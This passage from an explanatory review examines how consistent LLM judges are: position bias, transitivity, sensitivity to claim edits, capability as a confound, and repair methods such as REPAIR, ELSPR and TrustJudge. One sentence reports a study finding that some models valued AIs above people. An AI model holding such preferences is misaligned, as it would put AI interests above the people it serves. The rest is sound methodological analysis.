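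However, both measures compare overall distributions, so they can miss disagreement about individual texts. If human quality estimates were spread symmetrically, a judge that ranked every text in reverse could still have a ratio of 1 and a distance of zero. Correlations between human and model ratings of the same items are more informative, and these were between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

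The image judges had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, so their ratings separated the images clearly, but their agreement with people was low. The researchers suggest that these judges were measuring a different quality from the one people had in mind. None of the judges passed the prompt-consistency test, however, so they were not consistent in every respect.

### Failing to notice changes that matter

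A judge can also be stable because it ignores information. Chen and colleagues measured this with scientific claims that may go further than their evidence. They calculated two scores from small edits to a sentence:

S = share of edits that preserve the claim after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of edits that change the claim after which the verdict changes

Suppose the original sentence is "The drug may reduce pain in adults." Replacing "adults" with "all patients" widens the claim, and removing "may" makes it more certain. Both edits should change a judge's verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. Reformatting the sentence, making its tone more formal or reordering its clauses should not change the verdict.

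One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then independently labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. They saw the evidence and decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. On average, two annotators gave the same label 85.2% of the time. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. This left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that preserved it.

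Seven judges, from model families that had neither written nor checked the edits, then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts using cut-offs chosen to keep each judge's S at or above 0.90. S averaged 0.945, but R averaged only 0.319. The judges changed their verdicts about six times as often for real changes as for superficial ones, but they missed about two-thirds of the real changes.

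The judges were better at detecting when a claim had been made broader (average R of 0.383) than when it had been made more certain (0.262). Replacing "some" with a stronger quantifier such as "all" changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also prove that S places no limit on R. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0. Meta's Llama 4 Scout came closest to this, with an S of 0.979 and an R of 0.093, and it repeated its grade for a sentence 97% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, but repeated its grades only 41% of the time, less than any other judge. Across the seven judges, the rank correlation between repeatability and R, calculated from the published table, is −0.46. With so few judges, the interval runs from about −0.90 to 0.44, so the data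 don't show that repeatable judges are generally less sensitive.

These edits are deliberately small and concern one kind of judgement. Two ordinary chatbot answers usually differ in many ways, so a judge with a low R might still agree with people on most pairs. Some judges' grades also clustered on a few values, which may have hidden small changes in their assessments. In a pairwise test, a judge that detects no difference between two answers may choose by position, which swapping the answers would reveal.

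### Repeatability or logical consistency?

Three of the six studies in the table below tested only whether a judge repeats itself, and none of the six measured transitivity.

| Study | What varied between evaluations | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | Nothing | Repeatability |
| Sunkavalli, main reliability test | Nothing | Repeatability |
| *Toward Cultural Alignment* | Nothing | Repeatability |
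| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Order of the answers | Repeatability mixed with commutativity |
| Choi and colleagues | Small details of the prompt | Stability under rewording |
| Chen and colleagues, S | Wording of the claim, but not its meaning | Stability under rewording |

The scoring studies bear indirectly on logical consistency. Suppose a judge sees three answers separately and gives them fixed scores of 80, 60 and 40. Apart from ties, preferences based on such scores are transitive, because they cannot form a cycle, and commutative, because presentation order cannot affect them. This is true even if the scores are very unlike human ones.

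The correlations give a rough idea of how often those preferences would match people's. If two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, the probability that they rank a random pair in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. On that assumption, Tiwari's judges would agree with people on about 59% and 61% of pairs, and Sunkavalli's on 66% to 69% of pairs of Brazilian essays. These percentages are estimates from the published correlations, and neither study reports them.

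They apply only to preferences worked out from scores. The same models might choose differently when given two answers side by side, as the judges in SAGE sometimes did.

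## Is the link a by-product of model capability or of the task?

A more capable model should be more accurate at picking the better answer and less likely to change its verdict when the answers swap places. Commutativity and agreement with people would then rise together across models because both depend on capability, even if making a given judge more commutative would hardly improve its agreement.

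Suppose two judges each add one point to whichever answer they see first. For one pair of answers, the stronger judge rates the better answer three points higher before the bonus, so it picks that answer in either order. The weaker judge rates it only half a point higher, so it picks whichever answer comes first and is right in only one of the two orders. Although both judges have the same position bias, the weaker one is less consistent and less accurate because it barely detects the difference in quality.

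### Splitting the gap between two judges

The formula H − 0.5 = c(a − 0.5) can be used to estimate roughly how much commutativity alone could contribute to a gap in agreement. In Liu and colleagues' results for SummEval with direct prompting, Gemma-2-9B agreed with people on 73.8% of pairs and Llama-2-7B on 57.5%, a gap of 16.3 points. Commutativity was 78.1% for Gemma and 57.5% for Llama, and calculated accuracy on stable pairs was 80.5% for Gemma and 63.0% for Llama.

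If Llama had Gemma's commutativity but kept its own accuracy on stable pairs, its agreement would be 0.5 + 0.781 × 0.130, or 60.2%, a gain of 2.7 points. If it had Gemma's accuracy on stable pairs but kept its own commutativity, its agreement would be 0.5 + 0.575 × 0.305, or 67.5%, a gain of 10.0 points. The remaining 3.6 points of the gap between the two models appear only when both improve, because each extra stable pair raises agreement more when the judge is more accurate on such pairs.

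The table repeats this new calculation for a second model and a second task. All figures are percentage points.

| Task and weaker judge | Gap to Gemma-2-9B | From commutativity alone | From accuracy alone | Only when both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, Llama-2-7B | 16.3 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| SummEval, Zephyr-7B-beta | 12.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| NovelEval, Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
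| NovelEval, Zephyr-7B-beta | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

On SummEval, Gemma's lead over Llama comes mostly from being right more often on stable pairs. On NovelEval, all ten models had similar accuracy on stable pairs, and most or all of Gemma's lead comes from having more of these pairs. The Llama results are less certain because Llama-2-7B's agreement rate is suspiciously identical on the two tasks.

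The calculation again assumes that H averages both presentation orders. The paper doesn't state this, but its appendix describes comparing every pair in both orders.

This split is arithmetic and says nothing about causes. Gemma's higher commutativity may itself come from being a more capable model.

### Larger models from the same family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in training and leaves mainly size. Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama-2 and Phi-3 on three tasks with two kinds of prompt, for a total of twelve comparisons. The larger model was more commutative in all twelve, agreed more with the human labels in eleven and was more transitive in ten. The exception for agreement was Phi-3 on event ordering with chain-of-thought prompting.

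These results fit the common-cause explanation, but they come from only four models. The gains in commutativity and agreement also varied widely. With direct prompting, going from Llama-2-7B to 13B on SummEval raised commutativity by 1.8 points and agreement by 0.8. With chain-of-thought, it raised commutativity by 17.5 points and agreement by 11.6.

Developers rarely publish the sizes of commercial models, but price gives a rough ordering. In Norman and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 cost $1, $3 and $5 per million input tokens. Their flip rates on JudgeBench were 16.4%, 8.5% and 2.2%, and their kappas were 0.653, 0.782 and 0.875. GPT-5.4 likewise had a lower flip rate than GPT-5.4-mini (10.5% against 19.6%) and a higher kappa (0.606 against 0.372).

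Among the three Qwen3 models that Feng and colleagues tested on SAGE, consistency did not always increase with total size. The 30-billion-parameter model changed its verdict more often than the 4-billion-parameter model, on both easy and hard answers. However, the two larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word they produce. Consistency did increase with the number of parameters in use.

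| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 0.162 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 0.098 | 0.331 |

Three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, so this is only a possible explanation. It also fails for the older Qwen2.5 models, which use all their parameters. On the hard set, the 3B version had an instability of 0.687 and the 7B version 0.815. M-Prometheus-7B, which other researchers trained from the 7B version to act as a judge, had an instability of 0.528. Models of the same size can therefore differ more in consistency than models of different sizes.

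### Size and agreement in two larger comparisons

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested the effect of size more directly. It compared four Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The models judged answer pairs from LLMBar, Chatbot Arena votes and PandaLM, a benchmark of human preferences between answers to general instructions.

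Only the first step up in size, from 1.7B to 4B, brought a clear gain. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, with a smaller gain on Arena. No other step between neighbouring models made a statistically significant difference after correction for the 18 tests. On PandaLM, the 32B model was slightly less accurate than the 1.7B model, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate on LLMBar across the eight judges. Four of these judges are similar MiniMax releases, with flip rates between 11.7% and 14.7%, so the correlation depends heavily on how the Qwen3 models compare with that group. It is therefore weaker evidence for a common cause than its size suggests.

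Results for the smallest Qwen3 model show that greater consistency alone might do little to improve accuracy. The model changed its verdict on 32.0% of LLMBar pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge with that flip rate could still reach 84% accuracy, but this one scored 46.3%, which implies that it was right on only about 45% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Many LLMBar answers are designed to mislead judges, and they apparently misled this model in both orders. Lowering its flip rate alone to MiniMax-M2.7's 14.7% would leave its accuracy at about 45%.

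*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of size comparisons. In it, 54 models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, as three expert annotators had done. The table gives each model's average Cohen's kappa with the annotators, whose average kappa with one another was 0.801.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
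| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.765 | – | 120B: 0.756 |

Larger models usually agree more with people, but the gains stop near the level at which annotators agree with each other. Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo scored 0.774, compared with 0.720 for GPT-5-Chat.

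The study calls four of its judges "super-consistent", meaning that they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Each judge scored every answer with two prompts that gave the answer and the reference in different orders, but the researchers averaged the results and did not measure swap consistency.

This test also included two of the Qwen3 models from SAGE. Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its verdict more often than Qwen3-4B on SAGE, but agreed slightly more with people on this test (0.780 versus 0.749). This is weak evidence against a general link, because scoring against a reference is a different task from choosing between two answers.

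### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Other research looks at choices that have no right answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible events they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers drew the events from a set of 500, showed pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

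Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fell below 1% for the largest models. Random preferences would give 25%. This result supports the part of the common-cause explanation that links capability to transitivity, but it uses no human labels, so it doesn't test whether capability also goes with human agreement. They also found that some models valued AIs above people, so a model's preferences can be coherent without being shared by people.

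Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* and got a different result. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should not prefer B to the improved version. Each set of seven comparisons with an unrelated outcome passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

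| Model | Sets passed without reasoning | Sets passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model did best both times, and letting a model reason first made more difference than switching from the smallest model to the largest. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of sets, about as many as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with capability.

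The two findings can both be true. Mazeika and colleagues covered a wide range of models and looked for cycles among three options. Ajayi and colleagues required seven results to be in the right order, so a single small dip counts as a failure. However, a model can pass their test simply by rejecting all seven versions every time, because its results never decrease.

### Close answers

The answers being compared can also affect consistency and agreement together. When two answers are almost equally good, the judge is more likely to change its verdict and also more likely to disagree with the label. Imagine a judge with a commutativity of 95% and an accuracy on stable pairs of 95% when answers are far apart, and 65% on both measures when they are close. The same judge would get very different results on two test sets:

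| Share of close pairs in the test | Commutativity | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 86% |
| 80% | 71% | 66% |

Consistency and agreement with humans can rise or fall together from one benchmark to another because the pairs differ, even when the judge is the same. Comparing judges on the same pairs avoids this problem, but combining results from different benchmarks does not. The same effect can produce a correlation within one judge's results, because the pairs on which its verdicts are unstable will tend to be the ones on which it disagrees with people.

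In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that position bias in 15 LLM judges depended strongly on the quality gap between answers and only weakly on text length. Position bias was also more common on pairs where the judges disagreed with one another.

Their measure of the quality gap makes part of the first result inevitable, however. They calculated how often one model's answers beat another's according to the judge itself, counted every changed verdict as a tie, and took the distance from 50%. If the judge never declares a tie, and w is the model's share of wins on stable pairs, this gives:

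quality gap = c × |w − 0.5|

A model that wins 90% of stable pairs would have a gap of 0.36 with a judge that has 90% commutativity, and 0.24 with one that has 60%. Lower consistency therefore makes the measured gap smaller, even if the answers are the same.

Judges are also less consistent on close pairs when closeness is measured independently of the judge, though the effect is not always strong. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, models changed their verdicts much more often on pairs with similar teacher ratings. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) measured closeness by the gap between two research papers' peer-review scores. When the gap was larger, judgments were more consistent after the papers' order was swapped, but this effect was weak, though statistically significant.

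### Different tasks

The link between commutativity and agreement nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues' models ordered events. A judge that is consistent on one task may also be inconsistent on another, and SAGE's consistency rankings change greatly between categories. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked ninth of the thirteen judges overall but second on mathematics, where its instability was 0.214. On precise instruction following, its instability was 0.585.

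Ties may partly explain the difference. When the same model answers a mathematics question six times, all six answers will often be correct, and a judge that declares a tie in both presentation orders counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent on the hard mathematics answers than on the easy ones, with an instability of 0.292 compared with 0.367.

Two recent studies disagree on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o-mini is the more consistent judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the two changed their verdicts about equally often on MT-Bench, but Haiku was far more stable on JudgeBench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested both on summaries from SummEval, where Haiku gave 908 order-dependent results and GPT-4o-mini gave 329. In 794 of the 908, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders. The studies also used different prompts, so the task may not be the only reason their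 results differ.

### Noisy labels and similar judges

Mistakes in the human labels make good judges look more alike. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the judge's errors, the measured agreement H′ is:

H′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(H − 0.5)

If 10.6% of labels are wrong, as roughly estimated for MT-Bench, a true 10-point difference between two judges shrinks to 7.9 points. If a quarter are wrong, it shrinks to 5. This alone wouldn't change the correlation with commutativity, because all differences between judges shrink by the same factor. But the random error from testing on a limited number of pairs doesn't shrink, so it affects the judges' ranking more.

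If the wrong labels are mostly on close pairs, making a judge more stable on those pairs will barely raise its measured agreement. If the labels on close pairs were random, a stable verdict would match them 50% of the time, the same as an unstable one.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much room the labels leave for judges to improve. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 with the annotators, compared with 0.920 between people. On 200 technical support questions from *Judge's Verdict*, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, compared with 0.562 between people. Differences between good judges on the second set may reflect little more than noise in the labels.

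A correlation also weakens when the judges span a narrow range, which may happen on MT-Bench, where most kappas are very close together. Across Norman and colleagues' 17 judges, commutativity and kappa on JudgeBench have a Pearson correlation of 0.89. Among the nine judges with middling kappas (0.545 to 0.720), the correlation is 0.59, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.90. A study of only those nine might have reported no significant link. Adding a few very weak models to a study can make a modest link look strong.

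### Controlling for capability

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would be related among judges with the same score on a third. For commutativity x, human agreement y and capability z, the formula is:

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

None of the studies above reports the correlation between LLM judges' consistency and their agreement with humans after controlling for capability. Norman and colleagues' tables contain enough data for a rough estimate, with a judge's kappa on JudgeBench standing in for its general capability. On MT-Bench, commutativity and kappa have a correlation of 0.742. The correlation with JudgeBench kappa is 0.537 for MT-Bench commutativity and 0.654 for MT-Bench kappa. The partial correlation is therefore (0.742 − 0.351) ÷ √(0.712 × 0.572), or 0.61.

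The table shows this new calculation and two variations for the same 17 judges, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Benchmark for commutativity and kappa | Stand-in for capability | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | JudgeBench kappa | 0.74 | 0.61 (0.17 to 0.85) |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench kappa | 0.74 | 0.60 (0.15 to 0.84) |
| JudgeBench | RewardBench kappa | 0.89 | 0.60 (0.14 to 0.84) |

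Capability, measured this way, accounts for only part of the link. The rest could still be an arithmetic effect, especially on MT-Bench, where the more commutative judges were apparently no more accurate on the pairs where their verdicts were stable.

A benchmark kappa is also an imperfect stand-in for capability, so controlling for it removes only part of capability's influence. Unstable verdicts lower the kappa too, so controlling for it may also remove some of the effect of consistency. A score from a test that involves no judging, such as a mathematics or general-knowledge exam, would avoid this second problem.

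A simpler check is to compare judges of similar capability. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B have almost the same kappa on JudgeBench (0.283 and 0.289), but on MT-Bench Llama changes its verdict on fewer pairs (7.7% against 18.9%) and has a higher kappa (0.465 against 0.406). Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7 are also evenly matched on JudgeBench, and Kimi, which is more commutative on MT-Bench, has a higher kappa there (0.461 against 0.430).

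When the 17 judges are ranked by JudgeBench kappa and paired with their neighbours from the bottom up, they form eight pairs, with Claude Opus 4.6 left over. In six of the pairs, the more commutative judge has the higher MT-Bench kappa. A result at least this strong would occur by chance about 14% of the time, and several of the differences in kappa are tiny.

A convincing study would need more judges. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation at the usual 5% significance level, with one capability score as the control, the approximate numbers are:

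| True partial correlation | Judges needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 195 |

These numbers hold only if each judge is an independent data point. Models from the same family share training data and methods, so a study that relied on a few families would need more judges. All the judges would have to evaluate the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers would have to report accuracy on stable pairs separately to remove the arithmetic link.

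## Does making a judge more consistent bring it closer to human judgement?

Researchers have tested this by making one judge more consistent and measuring its agreement with people before and after. Comparing different judges cannot settle the question, because a more capable model may be both more consistent and closer to people. To make a judge more consistent, researchers have cleaned its training data, repaired its verdicts after it gave them, and changed the prompt or the way they read a verdict from the model.

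Because an unstable pair counts as half a match with the human label, making some pairs stable and leaving every other verdict alone has a predictable effect:

change in human agreement = change in commutativity × (u − 0.5)

Here u is the judge's accuracy on the newly stable pairs. Even if all the new verdicts are right, ten extra points of commutativity add only five points of agreement. Detecting effects this small requires a large test set, and most of the experiments below used small ones.

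### Training on repaired labels

Liu and colleagues suspected that contradictory labels in training data make models contradict themselves. Their method, REPAIR, replaces the labels with a set that contains no contradictions:

1. Give each item a win-loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in.
2. Rank the items by that rate.
3. Write a new label for every pair that the ranking puts in order. Tied items get no label.
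4. Optionally, add a "which is worse?" version of each question with the opposite answer.

Suppose annotators compared four summaries and found that A beat B, B beat C, C beat A and A beat D. The rates are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D. REPAIR then ranks A above B and C, and all three above D. This removes the cycle and turns four labels into five. But REPAIR reversed the label that put C above A only because A had also beaten D, and the new label is wrong if people actually prefer C to A.

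The main experiment used human comparisons of summaries from the Summarize from Feedback dataset. These labels were already very consistent, so the researchers flipped 10% of them at random, which cut transitivity from 98.4% to 87.6%. REPAIR turned the 14,800 noisy labels into 30,900 consistent ones, or 61,800 with the negated questions. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the labels.

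| Training data | Human agreement | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired labels | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired labels and negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Training on the repaired labels made the judge more consistent than training on the noisy ones, but barely changed its agreement with people. The negated questions raised negation invariance by 27 points, but didn't improve agreement either.

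The test was too small to detect the expected effect. Commutativity rose by 2.8 points, which could add at most 1.4 points of agreement even if every newly stable verdict were right. The test covered 200 instances. If each is a single comparison, an agreement rate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points. Each instance is more likely to be a text with several summaries, since the transitivity score needs five summaries. At the training data's average of 6.3 comparisons per text, the margin would be about 2.5 points, still larger than the possible gain.

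The repaired dataset was also twice as large as the noisy one, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random sample of repaired labels the same size as the noisy set. Commutativity rose from 79.6% to 88.9%, but human agreement fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. They attribute this fall, which is within the margin of error on the narrower reading of "instance", to information lost in the sampling. It is harder to explain why the model trained on noisy labels had a commutativity of 88.4% in the first experiment and 79.6% in the second. That difference is three times the gain that REPAIR produced in the first experiment.

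Other ways of estimating the ranking gave similar results. When the Bradley–Terry model replaced the win-loss rate, transitivity reached 98.6% and agreement was 71.2%, compared with 71.3% for the noisy labels.

Consistency may still be useful when a sorting algorithm uses a judge's verdicts. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages, repaired labels raised pairwise agreement only from 74.7% to 75.0%, but the correlation between the model's sorted ranking and the reference ranking rose from 0.581 to 0.610. But GPT-3.5 produced the reference rankings, so this result does not directly measure agreement with people.

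### Filtering out cyclic preferences

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deletes contradictory training examples instead of rewriting them. Qwen2.5-Max, a large Alibaba model, produced the labels by comparing answers from 14 chatbots in both orders. The filter finds groups of answers that form a loop of preferences, ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins, and discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking. This removes about 20% of the data.

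The filter leaves fewer examples of position bias in the training data, as well as fewer cycles. When swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict, the filter treats the pair as a tie. It then removes any verdict that conflicts with the final ranking. Because the main training data contain no "tie" verdicts, this includes at least one of the two verdicts on each such pair.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets, with and without the filter. They measured non-transitivity as the share of answers that appear in any cycle, which is much higher than the share of triples with a cycle. On average, filtering cut non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50% and raised agreement with human annotators from 66.5% to 67.1%. The gains in agreement ranged from 0 to 1.2 points across the datasets.

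Agreement with humans did not fall for any dataset, which is mildly encouraging. But all the models answered the same 650 or so questions, and with that many questions each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The researchers also trained models on data from which they had deleted 20% at random. These models were about as non-transitive as those trained on unfiltered data, so consistency does depend on which examples are removed. The comparison of human agreement does not include the models trained on randomly reduced data.

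On average, the filtered students were far more consistent than their teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, but agreed with people slightly less often. The teacher had a non-transitivity of 67.96% and agreed with people 68.9% of the time.

### Removing cycles after the judge has finished

Inconsistencies can also be repaired after a judge has given its verdicts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare SummEval summaries of 30 source texts, produced by eight summarisation systems. Each model judged every pair three times on each of four criteria. The researchers then ranked the eight systems in several ways and compared these rankings with the human ranking.

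One of their methods finds the smallest set of verdicts whose reversal removes every cycle. The size of that set is the quantity Slater proposed in 1961. The table compares the coherence of this method with that of ranking the systems by their share of wins. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | Triples with a cycle | Texts with at least one cycle | τ from win rates | τ after removing cycles |
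|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Removing cycles brought one judge closer to human judgement, moved another further away and left two unchanged. Eight systems make only 28 pairs, so each change amounts to one pair of systems swapping places. The results show no sign of a benefit, but the test is too coarse to rule out a small one.

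Gupta and Kumar argue that low average rates hide how many texts contain a cycle. This is partly what chance would produce, because each text's eight summaries form 56 triples. A rate of 0.8% therefore means nearly half a cycle per text, and cycles scattered at random would affect about 36% of texts, close to Llama's 33.3%. Mistral's cycles are concentrated in fewer texts than chance would predict, since a rate of 4.1% scattered at random would affect about 90% of them. Its worst text had 17 cyclic triples, more than the average of 14 expected if coin flips decided every comparison.

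The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the small number of cycles, which left little to repair. Most of Mistral's disagreement with people, for example, was logically consistent. It put only 15 of the 28 pairs of systems in the human order, yet about 96% of its triples had no cycle.

Breaking a cycle can also reverse a correct verdict, as it did for the toy judge. If an isolated cycle of three has two correct verdicts and one wrong one, reversing any of them produces a ranking, so a random choice reverses a correct verdict two times out of three. If the judge is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, four in five of its three-item cycles have only one wrong verdict, and breaking cycles at random would lower its accuracy slightly. With more items, other comparisons help identify the wrong verdict, but they come from the same judge and may be wrong too.

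### Why more comparisons can help

Xu and colleagues improved a ranking in a different way. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic leaderboard, has a judge compare every chatbot with one fixed baseline and ranks the chatbots by their win rates. The researchers instead ran a round-robin tournament among 20 chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo judged every match in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its averaged preferences into a strength score for each chatbot.

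With both methods corrected for answer length, the tournament raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4% and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. This is a small gain, measured on one set of 20 chatbots. The Kendall figures imply that the tournament put about 177 of the 190 pairs of chatbots in the human order, compared with 173 for the fixed baseline.

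Cycle removal cannot explain it, because the overall win rates of the 20 chatbots contained no cycles. With a fixed baseline, the ranking depended on which chatbot was the baseline. When Xu and colleagues tried each chatbot in turn, two of the resulting rankings gave the same position to only 61% of chatbots on average. A tournament reduces the effect of any one opponent's peculiarities and collects far more verdicts.

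More verdicts can produce a better ranking even if each verdict is no more reliable. Suppose a judge prefers the better chatbot's answer on 55% of questions, with independent errors. The better chatbot will be ahead about 84% of the time after 100 questions and about 98% of the time after 400. Cycle removal adds no verdicts, so it can't improve the ranking in this way. More verdicts also don't correct a systematic error. If the judge prefers the worse chatbot's answer on 55% of questions, collecting more verdicts makes the wrong ranking more likely.

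It also matters which comparisons the judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker show that under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the evidence for a ranking (its log-likelihood) by exactly the gap in strength between the two items. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger item should win 52.5% of the time, so a win for the weaker item is almost no evidence of an error. With a gap of 3, the stronger item should win 95.3% of the time, so a win for the weaker item is strong evidence of an error.

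Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges' rankings got worse as their errors moved from pairs close in quality to pairs far apart. In experiments with six real judges and two sets of texts, consistency under swapping correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps, but only at 0.25 on the closest quarter. Cycles mostly involve items of similar quality, so breaking one tends to reorder only neighbouring items.

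Xu and colleagues also propose SWIM, a tournament that picks opponents of similar strength as it goes along. Adding a chatbot to a list of 20 takes five matches instead of 19, and the rankings were nearly as good.

### Averaging over both orders

Many judges give a probability for each answer as well as a verdict. To remove the effect of order, researchers can average the two probabilities:

preference for A = [P(A wins when shown first) + P(A wins when shown second)] ÷ 2

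Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders makes it perfectly commutative. If the judge prefers the same response in both orders, its verdict doesn't change, because the average of two probabilities above one half is also above one half. If its preference changes with the order, the stronger preference determines the verdict.

The formula at the start of this section therefore applies exactly, provided the judge always names a winner. For a judge with a commutativity of 76%, averaging raises commutativity by 24 points. Agreement with humans rises by 2.4 points if averaging picks the right answer on 60% of the unstable pairs, but doesn't change if it picks the right answer on half of them. Averaging helps only when position bias has been hiding a weak but correct preference.

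Some judges do have such hidden preferences. Averaging raised Llama-3-8B's correlation with human ratings in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In Liu and colleagues' sorting test, it improved all five models' rankings, by 0.012 to 0.041.

The effect on chatbot answers is less clear. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) measured judges' agreement with humans on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers and combining the verdicts helped mainly the models that often changed their verdicts, as the formula predicts. For GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, none of the strategies made a statistically significant difference, but the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than 4 to 5 points. The highest agreement, 71.0%, came from combining the swap with a stronger prompt, which left fewer ties.

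### Turning ties into verdicts

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to judges that may declare a tie. The usual method records a tie whenever the two orders give different results. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie over both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose a judge gives A 50%, B 40% and a tie 10% in one order, then A 30%, B 65% and a tie 5% in the other. The usual method records a tie, but TrustJudge picks B, whose total is 105 against 80 for A.

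The researchers tested this on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, using reference verdicts that people had checked. They counted a set of five answers as a violation if the comparisons between them contained a cycle or contradictory ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Violations, usual method | Violations, TrustJudge | Exact match, usual method | Exact match, TrustJudge |
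|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69 | 17.76 | 72.06 | 78.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03 | 8.46 | 75.67 | 81.68 |
| GPT-4o | 24.33 | 6.01 | 78.67 | 81.51 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22 | 4.40 | 80.42 | 81.61 |

Both measures improved for every judge, but both also favor judges that tie less often. Wang and colleagues trace most violations to ties, so a method that breaks ties automatically removes many violations. Exact match counts a tie as wrong when the reference has a winner. If a judge ties on 10% of such pairs, replacing each tie with a coin flip would add five points on average. For Llama-3.1-70B, replacing ties on 2.4% of pairs with coin flips would match the gain of 1.19 points. A fairer test would give half credit for a tie, or compare TrustJudge with random tie-breaking.

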